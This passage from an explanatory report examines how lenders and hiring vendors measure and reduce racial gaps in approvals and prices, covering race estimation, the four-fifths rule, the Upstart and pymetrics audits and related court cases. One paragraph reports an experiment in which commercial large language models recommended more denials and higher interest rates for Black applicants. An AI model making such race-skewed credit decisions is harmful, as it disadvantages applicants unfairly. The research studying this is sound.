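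The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because percentage-point gaps tend to grow with the denial rate. Suppose every lender discriminated equally, raising minority applicants' odds of denial by 30%. A lender that denies 3% of white applicants would then deny 3.9% of similar minority applicants, while one that denies 10% would deny 12.6%. The stricter lender would have the larger gap even with no difference in unobserved risk. The evidence on loan performance supports their interpretation more strongly, because stricter lenders had fewer delinquent loans even among borrowers with similar recorded characteristics.

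Bhutta and colleagues also looked for bias that a regression on denials would miss. They found no clear evidence that lenders discouraged minority borrowers from applying, but minority borrowers reported poorer service. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or failed verification, the same part of the process that critics of the Boston research had pointed to.

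The Boston and 2024 regressions test for disparate treatment, and The Markup's comes closest to that too, because it compares applicants with similar finances. Bhutta and colleagues say that disparate impact is outside their scope. Someone who challenges the use of credit scores, or an automated system as a whole, can't accept those variables as controls at the first legal step. For that complaint, the relevant gap is closer to nine points than to two, and Bhutta and colleagues estimate that following the automated recommendations alone would also have produced a gap of about nine. The approval rates of 82% and 92% give an impact ratio of 0.89, so lenders pass the four-fifths rule even though they deny Black applicants more than twice as often.

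A risk-adjusted regression would be a natural way to examine, at the second step, whether risk justifies the gap, but mortgage data make this difficult. Bhutta and colleagues note that default, the obvious outcome to predict, is a poor guide to a loan's profitability. The government guarantees many of the loans, and borrowers of different races repay early at different rates.

An experiment can test for disparate treatment without controls. Bowen, Price and colleagues took real HMDA applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked commercial large language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially when credit scores were low. According to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, the pattern appeared in several generations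 of models from three leading firms. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

Because the researchers assigned race, no omitted variable can explain the difference. But a lender wouldn't normally state an applicant's race in the request, so the experiment shows how the models respond to that information, not how often they would receive it. The same experiment would find no difference in Fannie Mae's system, which has no race field to change, even though the system gives Black applicants fewer favourable recommendations.

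## Measuring approval and pricing gaps in credit models

A credit score can determine both whether someone gets a loan and what the loan costs. A borrower approved at 30% interest may be much worse off than one approved at 15%, so analysts have to measure gaps in both approvals and prices. Lenders also have far more applications than most employers, so even a tiny gap is often statistically significant.

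Applicants' race is usually unknown. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask for it except to test their own compliance, and few do so. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that having an accepted way to estimate race gives lenders a reason not to collect it.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

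The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census figures on the race of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′

Here r is a racial group, s is the applicant's surname, and g is the small area where the applicant lives. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area, which is not the same as the group's share of the area's residents.

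Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's area is home to one in 100,000 of the country's white residents and four in 100,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying each surname share by the matching area figure gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

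The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin and colleagues consider this often implausible, because relatives with the same surname may live near each other. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed still called BISG the industry standard, partly because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published its own version in 2014. The CFPB had already used estimated race in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally Bank $98 million, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties of that size.

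### Thresholds and probability weights

The analyst then uses the probabilities to calculate approval rates. One method is to set a threshold, say 80%, and count an applicant as a member of a group only if the probability exceeds it. This leaves out everyone else, including the applicant above. Another method is to weight applicants by probability, so that applicant counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. A group's approval rate is then its total weight among approved applicants divided by its total weight among all applicants.

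*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an imaginary town to show how assigning people to groups with a threshold can exaggerate an approval gap. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who guesses group from neighbourhood, using a 50% threshold, would assign everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group. The analyst would then count every approved person as A and every rejected person as B, and measure a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

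The table gives the results for four lending policies in the same town. The first two are from Chen and colleagues. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Approved in rich neighbourhood | Approved in poor neighbourhood | True gap | Gap with threshold | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| A 90%, B 70% | A 50%, B 30% | 36 | 48 | 19 |
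| A 80%, B 50% | A 80%, B 50% | 30 | 12 | 5 |

Weighting measures the gap correctly when the lender approves neighbours from both groups at the same rate. It understates the gap when members of A are approved more often than their neighbours from B, and overstates it when members of A are approved less often. A threshold tends to overstate the gap when approval depends heavily on the neighbourhood.

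Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

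Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, try to correct the weights by regressing approval on the race probabilities. All three work for Stratyfy, a software vendor. Their method assumes that approval depends on race but, once race is accounted for, is unrelated to the name or address used to estimate race. That is true in the last row of the table, where the regression gives exactly 30 points. In the first row, approval depends only on the neighbourhood, so the regression gives an impossible 250.

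Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest estimating race from the surname alone, with an adjustment for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, this reduced the typical error in the Black–white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. An error of 10.6 points is larger than the difference between cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.90.

A related method, BIRDiE, allows address to affect approval directly. It assumes only that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race in the same place (*ℓBISG*, 2026). This assumption is more plausible, but it could fail for a category as broad as Hispanic if surnames partly reflect how recently a family immigrated.

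Estimated race also distorts price comparisons. Suppose Black borrowers pay 24% on average and white borrowers pay 20%. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured averages become 23% and 20.2%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. Xin and colleagues show that such mislabelling also affects regression coefficients. The errors may not be random, however. In North Carolina data that linked voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by postcode, the errors varied with local income and racial composition, so estimated race could make a gap look larger or smaller.

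The p-value doesn't reflect these errors, just as it didn't reflect the duplicate applications in the 100,000-applicant example.

### Approval ratios and price gaps

For approvals, analysts compute the same impact ratio as in hiring, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio. For scores and prices they commonly use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation for all applicants:

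SMD = (average for group B − average for group A) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a model charges group A an average annual percentage rate (APR) of 22% and group B 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.30. Because the SMD has no units, an analyst can compare gaps in APRs with gaps in credit scores. Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023) lists both measures among those in common use, along with comparisons of the full distribution of scores.

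A lender can turn a price gap into an approval gap, so neither measure is enough alone. In the table, APRs in each group follow a bell curve with the averages above, and the lender denies anyone whose APR would exceed its maximum.

| Maximum APR | A approved | B approved | Impact ratio | APR gap among those approved | SMD among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 1.6 points | 0.28 |
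| 25% | 69% | 58% | 0.84 | 0.8 points | 0.20 |

The stricter lender has half the price gap because it rejected the applicants who would have paid the most. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored the online lender Upstart, warns of the same trade-off.

### Choosing 0.80 or 0.90

In its work on Upstart, Relman Colfax treated a gap as practically significant if the impact ratio was below 0.90 or the SMD was above 0.30. The firm says many financial institutions use these thresholds themselves. The two thresholds aren't equivalent. If scores follow bell curves, an SMD of 0.30 gives an impact ratio of 0.90 only when the lender approves about 84% of the favoured group. If the lender approved 50% of that group, the ratio would be 0.76.

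FairPlay, which sells fairness-testing software, says no concrete thresholds exist but treats a denial rate more than 10% above the comparison group's as practically significant. It describes this measure as the counterpart to the adverse impact ratio, but approval and denial ratios can lead to very different conclusions, as the background-check example showed.

Black and colleagues found similar variety among lenders. One institution compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap. Another often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data. Several interviewees wanted clearer rules, and one engineer hoped the CFPB would issue guidance "with a number".

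Relman Colfax prefers 0.90 to 0.80 mainly because a lender can rebuild an automated credit model and measure the effect on both accuracy and disparity. An employer often finds it much harder to tell whether a different test would work as well, so it makes sense to wait for a larger gap before asking for a replacement. When a flag leads only to a search for a better model, a false alarm mostly wastes computing and staff time.

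A cut-off of 0.90 also catches more large gaps in denial rates than 0.80 does when a lender approves nearly everyone, a case where the impact ratio can miss them. A lender that approves 95% of one group fails at 0.90 if it denies more than 14.5% of the other, but fails at 0.80 only if it denies more than 24%.

Relman Colfax also argues that a size threshold can help applicants. In its example, an alternative model raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If any significant worsening ruled out an alternative, the small loss for women would block a large gain for Black applicants. With a threshold of 0.90, the lender could adopt the model because the ratio for women would remain above the threshold.

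### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's platform connects borrowers with banks and other lenders, and its model uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using this information might disadvantage people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have an independent monitor test the model and publish reports.

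Upstart's process has three stages:

1. A machine-learning model predicts the probability that the applicant will default or repay early.
2. A pricing engine turns those predictions into an APR.
3. Upstart offers the loan if the APR is within a participating lender's limits, and otherwise declines the applicant.

Relman Colfax tested all three stages on applicants from the first quarter of 2021. It excluded people who failed every partner's minimum requirements, so that the gaps would reflect Upstart's model and not the banks' own rules. It assigned everyone the same loan amount and term, and applied the limits of one large partner with the highest maximum APR.

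The firm estimated race with BISG weights, and sex from first names with an 80% threshold. It did not need to estimate age because applicants had given their dates of birth. It did not test gaps for American Indian or multiracial applicants because BISG estimates for them are too unreliable. It also did not control for credit history or income, since that could hide the impact of the model's own inputs.

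Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than white applicants and men, but only the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced higher APRs, though no standardized mean difference (SMD) exceeded 0.30. The SMDs for predicted default risk were below 0.30 too, so a test of the score alone would not have shown the approval gap.

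The true approval gap for Black applicants was probably larger than the measured one. BISG weights tend to understate gaps, and a bank with a high maximum APR approves people stricter banks would turn away. It is harder to say how far below 0.90 the ratio fell, because Relman Colfax kept many exact figures out of its public reports to protect commercially sensitive information.

A size threshold can also affect how people describe a result. Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", although the monitor did find some, all under the threshold. If APRs have a standard deviation of 6 points, an SMD just under 0.30 could mean that a group pays almost $180 more a year for each $10,000 it owes.

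### The disagreement over alternative models

The approval gap for Black applicants was still practically significant in early 2022. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax searched for versions of the model that would narrow the gap, mainly by dropping variables and retraining, and found two that stood out.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
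|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which Relman Colfax knew to be untrue.

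To decide how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, Relman Colfax measured how much the existing model's average error would vary between validation exercises. About two-thirds of the time, it would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. The firm reasoned that since Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, an alternative within the same range should also serve its business needs. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was not. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the firm recommended the method for future versions instead of Model 2.

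Upstart rejected that method and instead compares two models on the same sets of loans, measuring the uncertainty in the difference between the models. Suppose the existing model's error is 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of loans, and an alternative's is 95, 105 and 115. The alternative is worse by 5 on every set, even though its average error of 105 falls within the existing model's range.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether accuracy has fallen. Relman Colfax replies that a real loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter once the model is in use. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The firm is cautious about this result, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose which variables to remove.

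The sides in the argument over practical significance are reversed here, because Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to disregard a small loss of accuracy. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, and a 3.6% fall in expected profit, if it happened, might well matter to them.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart adopted 0.90 as the ratio below which it would search for alternatives with less disparate impact. But it planned to use its newest search technique only when the ratio was below 0.80, citing operational costs. For most cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to keep a more traditional method. Relman Colfax recommended using the new technique in both ranges if it worked.

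### Earnest's student loans

A Massachusetts case against Earnest, a student lender, also involved data about colleges. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave applicants a subscore for their college's Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which its former students default on loans. An applicant with an excellent payment record could therefore lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted.

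In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

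The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. Earnest must also test its underwriting models and automatic rejection rules every year and after events such as a model update. But the settlement gives no impact ratio for the alleged disparity and sets no cut-off for future tests. Earnest could apparently comply using a threshold of 0.80 or 0.90 and any reasonable method of estimating race, although those choices could determine whether it finds a problem.

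### Whether a hiring rule belongs in credit

Lenders can fairly object that the four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection, and that lending regulators never adopted it or any other numerical threshold. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation. A low ratio also doesn't show that the model is at fault. Upstart called approval gaps for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

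Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) raise a different objection to the focus on equal approval rates and prices. They argue that it neglects how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Suppose 80% of each of two groups would repay, and a lender approves 80% of each. It approves exactly the people who would repay in group A but picks at random in group B. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet the lender turns away a fifth of the creditworthy applicants in group B and none in group A.

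These are good reasons not to treat 0.80 as a safe harbour, and to check accuracy by group as well. But lenders still need to measure the size of a gap, because in samples as large as theirs even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Unlike a significance test, the impact ratio can at least show which of two alternative models narrows the gap more.

The case for any particular cut-off is weaker. The ratio of 0.89 for Black mortgage applicants in the previous section would narrowly fail a cut-off of 0.90. Outside mortgages, where lenders have to estimate race, errors in the estimate could easily change whether a ratio that close passes. A lender would do better to calculate the ratio with more than one method of estimating race, and to search for alternatives if any credible result falls below its threshold.

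## Training a model to pass the four-fifths rule

The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule to judge decisions that an employer had already made. A developer can also apply it to a model that nobody has used yet, by running the model on old data and changing it until the impact ratio reaches 0.80. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. With the rule added, the problem becomes:

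maximise accuracy, subject to (lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate) ≥ 0.80

Vendors have a reason to train their models to pass the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim point out that if a model passes the test the vendor expects a court to use, a rejected applicant may never get past the first legal step. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) finds that the rule significantly affects how vendors work.

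If raising the ratio of selection rates above 0.80 reduces accuracy, the training software will stop at 0.80. A model whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 fails by chance in about half of all batches of applicants. With 500 applicants in each of two groups and half of the favoured group selected, the true ratio would have to be about 0.89 for the model to pass 95% of the time.

### From a regulation to a software package

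Feldman, Friedler and colleagues brought the problem to computer scientists in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They wanted to certify that no model trained on a given data set could fail the rule, and to repair data sets that didn't qualify.

The certificate depends on how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the rest of the application. This is measured by the balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates. Guessing by coin toss gives an expected rate of 50%. In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose an analyst guesses that everyone selected belongs to A and everyone rejected belongs to B. The guess is wrong for the 50% of A who were rejected and the 41% of B who were selected, so the balanced error rate is 45.5%.

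Feldman and colleagues prove that if the impact ratio is 0.80 or lower, this error can't exceed ½ − β/8, where β is group B's selection rate. Here the limit is 0.5 − 0.41/8, or 44.9%. The actual error is slightly higher because the ratio, 0.82, is slightly above 0.80. To certify a data set, the analyst trains the best possible guesser on all the inputs. If its error is above the limit, no model using those inputs can fail the rule at that selection rate. But for an employer that selects 2% of group B, the limit is 49.75%, so the data set could be certified only if the inputs revealed almost nothing about group membership.

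The repair changes the inputs so that each person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the score that goes with that rank in a shared distribution. In one illustration, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. A developer can also move the scores only part of the way toward the shared distribution.

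The loss of accuracy varied greatly between data sets. When Feldman and colleagues fully repaired census data by sex, balanced accuracy in predicting who earned over $50,000 fell from about 74% to 72%. When they repaired German credit data by age, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than random guessing.

They also noted that their definition ignores statistical significance and that business necessity can excuse a disparity. Software packages spread the formula more widely than they spread these caveats. Watkins and colleagues surveyed fairness toolkits in February 2022 and counted more than 600,000 downloads. IBM's AI Fairness 360, pymetrics's Audit-AI and a package called Aequitas all suggested an 80% threshold, which Aequitas also applied to other measures, such as false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues mention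 a data scientist who noticed it was missing, looked in IBM's package and used 80%.

### Dropping or reweighting inputs

Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine among vendors, who build a model, test it for gaps between groups, remove the inputs that contribute to those gaps, and repeat until the model passes.

Suppose an employer scores applicants on a skills test and an interview. Within each group, the test correlates at 0.4 with job performance, the interview correlates at 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. Group B averages 0.8 standard deviations lower than group A on the test and 0.1 lower on the interview. The employer sets the cut-off to select half of group A.

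| Scoring method | Correlation with performance | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate mix | 0.50 | 24% | 0.48 |
| Interview given about five times the test's weight | 0.37 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Interview only | 0.30 | 46% | 0.92 |

Reweighting meets the constraint with less loss of accuracy than dropping the test. The employer still loses about a quarter of the original correlation, though part of that drop may not be a real loss if the performance ratings are tainted.

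Dropping inputs can also fail, because the remaining inputs may carry the same information. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, rescored people as if their protected attributes and close proxies matched those of the favoured group. Correcting the decisions that changed raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to "legal parity", because the features labelled as merit were still correlated with group membership.

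### Oversampling successful applicants

Another approach is to change the model's training examples. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, tested this on 2,501 applicants to a US service-industry employer. The employer had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants, giving impact ratios of 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

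The researchers trained models to predict those decisions from interview transcripts, a personality-style questionnaire, or both. They added copies of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, or synthetic applicants resembling them, until the training data had a chosen impact ratio, from 0.60 to 1.40. They trained 9,702 models in all, using many algorithms, and tested each on applicants it hadn't seen. The table shows results for the most accurate type of model, which used both sources, when it passed half of all applicants.

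| Training data | Accuracy | Black–white ratio | Hispanic–white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Oversampled to a ratio of 1.00 | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

Removing the entire gap from the training data therefore closed only a little of the gap in the model's decisions. Even a training ratio of 1.40, which strongly favoured minority applicants, raised the ratio for all non-white applicants only from 0.69 to 0.79, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This is probably because oversampling doesn't change the applicants' answers. If the answers that predict success are more common in one group, a model that relies on them will still select that group more often.

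Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the employer's past decisions. A model with perfect accuracy by this measure would reproduce the employer's adverse impact exactly. It is therefore unclear whether the employer would have lost any good applicants when accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can sometimes reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same overall accuracy can have very different gaps. In the oversampling experiment, the Black–white ratio of the best model using only interviews rose from 0.712 on the original data to 0.742 after oversampling to 1.00, while its accuracy went from 69.6% to 69.7%. Relman Colfax applied the same idea when it searched for alternatives to Upstart's model.

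The more models a developer tries, the more likely the best one is to have scored well by chance. Suppose 20 models all have a true ratio of 0.75, and the developer tests each one on a separate batch of 500 people from each group. If half of the favoured group passes, the best result will be about 0.86 on average. The developer should test the chosen model again on new data before reporting its ratio.

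### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

The best-documented commercial example is pymetrics, the vendor of game-based screening. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how it built a model for each client:

1. Typically 50 to 100 of the client's best employees played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players.
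2. It tested the model on a separate set of more than 10,000 players who had reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group.
3. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted best while keeping the lowest group's pass rate at 0.80 or more of the highest group's.
4. If no model met the standard, it didn't deploy one.

A team from Northeastern University examined the code in the summer of 2020. It checked whether the code calculated the ratio correctly, whether models used race or sex as inputs, whether corrupted data or staff errors could let a biased model pass the test, and whether preparing the data might distort the result. The team received a blank template, the code from seven completed projects, and the full data for one of them.

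The code calculated the ratio correctly, and the models didn't use demographic data. The auditors supplied manipulated employee data but couldn't produce a biased model that the test missed. However, they found that the software allowed a data scientist to upload a model without running the test. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that pymetrics "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state".

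The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test intersectional groups. They also didn't examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or how pymetrics monitored models after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in individual positions where employers had used pymetrics's models.

The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and kept the right to report unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although Wilson and colleagues say the company's staff didn't alter the methods or results. The protections were sensible, but the agreed scope probably mattered more than the payment. In a later white paper,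 pymetrics (2023) says it debiases each algorithm to ensure compliance with EEOC regulations. The audit can't support so broad a claim, because it took the company's reading of those regulations as given.

The pass-rate ratios measured on the test set are also less certain than its size suggests. If it had 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, and a model passed 30% of one group and 24% of another, the ratio would be 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.89.

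### A formula mistaken for the law

Watkins and colleagues object that computer scientists took one part of an employment regulation and called it "disparate impact," the name of a whole body of law. In toolkits the term means a ratio, which in law is at most evidence for the first of three steps in a disparate impact case. A developer who doesn't know this may treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance, in lending or housing as well as in hiring.

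They also invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A firm can transform its data until the ratio passes without learning why the gap arose. The ratio is easier to satisfy than the law, so they fear that certifying firms for meeting the ratio will reward them for avoiding more expensive work.

The objection to the name is convincing, and developers could easily change it. Fairlearn computes the same quantity but calls it a selection rate ratio. The claim about harm is more speculative. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data yet on how the toolkits affect communities, and that it is hard to show how much Feldman's paper contributed to the formula's spread.

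### What a passing ratio leaves out

Raghavan and Kim's criticism would apply even if every developer understood the law. A model that selects people at random has no predictive value, yet it fails a parity test only by chance. The lending example from Caro and colleagues showed that a model can also pass while predicting much less accurately for one group.

A model can also pass the four-fifths rule on one set of applicants and fail it on another. Suppose a model passes everyone with two years' experience. If 50% of group A and 45% of group B have that experience in the developer's data, the ratio is 0.90. In a city where the figures are 50% and 35%, the same model has a ratio of 0.70 and fails. A vendor therefore can't certify a model once for every client.

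The vendor can, however, choose test data that improve the ratio. If the data for the second city include 1,000 people from group B, 350 of whom have the experience, the vendor could add another 200 experienced people from that group. This would raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.92 without any change to the model. A vendor worried about a significance test could instead use a smaller sample, which makes the same difference less likely to be significant.

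Raghavan and Kim would keep parity tests but require three further checks before deployment:

- Predictive validity is how accurately the model predicts the outcome, measured at the cut-off that employers will use.
- Differential validity is the difference in that accuracy between groups.
- Subgroup calibration is whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to.

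They would also make firms document their data and choices, and wouldn't let a passed audit protect a firm from later legal challenge.

These checks would catch the random model and the one that works for only one group. They are harder to carry out than a parity test because they need outcomes as well as predictions. In a pymetrics project with 50 to 100 top employees, a group that made up a tenth of them would have only five to ten people, too few for a useful estimate of accuracy. If supervisors' ratings are biased, a model that reproduces the bias can also pass the checks. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge this problem and count it as an advantage of parity tests that they don't use the ratings.

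That is a good argument for keeping the constraint, even though it is crude. A lawsuit comes after people have lost jobs, whereas a test before deployment can stop a model with a ratio of 0.48 before it rejects anyone. Pressure to pass can also make developers look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, which many might not otherwise do. The constraint does the most harm when people stop investigating once a model passes. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes from early audits of hiring systems that auditing won't produce accountability on its own.

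### *Ricci* and the opposite legal risk

An employer that changes a model to help one racial group may face a claim of disparate treatment from another. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black candidates passed at less than 60% of the white rate on both exams. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

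The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had acted because of race, which was unlawful unless it had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A significant gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the city might have been able to justify the exams. An employer therefore can't safely discard results just because they fail the four-fifths rule. Feldman and colleagues call this a "circularity" that any repair has to address.

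The Court did allow employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race. Hickman and colleagues read this as permitting changes to the training data before anyone applies. They think using race as an input or building a separate model for each group is probably illegal, either as disparate treatment or under the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by group. Feldman's repair looks especially risky in hiring because it changes scores on the basis of sex, lowering the woman's from 750 to 625 and raising the man's from 500 to 625.

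Reweighting, oversampling and choosing among models are easier to defend because each produces a single model that gives applicants with the same answers the same score. In the earlier example, though, a rejected applicant from group A who did well on the skills test could still argue that the employer reduced the test's weight because of race. The legal position is less clear when an employer retrains a model already in use, since it is reacting to results, as New Haven did. Using the new model only for future applicants seems safer than rescoring people who already have a result.

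## What courts, agencies and audit laws accept

American courts don't have to accept the four-fifths rule, and most give it a modest role. A complainant may fail at the first legal step despite a ratio below 0.80 if the sample is small, and a ratio above 0.80 may not protect an employer if other statistics show a real gap. Section 4D allows exceptions in both directions, so a judge can look beyond the ratio without departing from the Guidelines.

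### *Watson*, *Fudge* and *Isabel*

The Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that employees can bring disparate impact claims against discretionary decisions as well as tests. Clara Watson, a Black employee of the Texas bank, had applied for four promotions, and white employees got all four. The bank had no formal criteria and left each decision to its supervisors.

In a part of Justice O'Connor's opinion that did not win a majority, four justices said a complainant's statistics must show disparities substantial enough to suggest that the practice caused them. They declined to set a required number of standard deviations. They described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts and noted that scholars had criticized it on technical grounds.

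The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, considered a low ratio from a small sample in *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985). It held that when data are limited, courts should require a statistically significant disparity instead of relying on the ratio. Under that approach, a claim based on the 30-applicant example would fail at the first step despite the ratio of 0.60.

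In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a finding of adverse impact even though the pass rates satisfied the four-fifths rule. Memphis had given police sergeants a written test for promotion to lieutenant, with a pass mark of 70. After the results came in, the city lowered the mark to 66, which brought the pass rates within the rule. The court considered other statistical comparisons of the two groups and wrote that it preferred to look at "the sum of statistical evidence".

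The decision makes sense because an impact ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. An employer that can choose the cut-off after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that gives a ratio above 0.80.

### *Jones v. City of Boston*

The clearest court ruling on a small gap is *Jones v. City of Boston*, which the First Circuit decided in 2014. Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for cocaine every year. From 1999 to 2006, about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with just under 0.3% for white officers and cadets. The department fired those who tested positive unless they accepted treatment and an unpaid suspension. Black officers and others who had lost jobs or job offers sued, arguing that the test was unreliable for Black people's hair.

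The pass rates were therefore about 98.7% and 99.7%. The z-value in the table assumes round numbers of 4,000 tests on Black employees and 10,000 on white employees.

| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.99 | Far above 0.80 |
| Difference in pass rates | 1 point | Below the two points at which the OFCCP's 2020 scale began to favour action |
| Ratio of positive tests | More than 4 to 1 | Above the 2.5 to 1 in the EEOC's arrest-record example |
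| z | 7.0 | Far above 1.96 |

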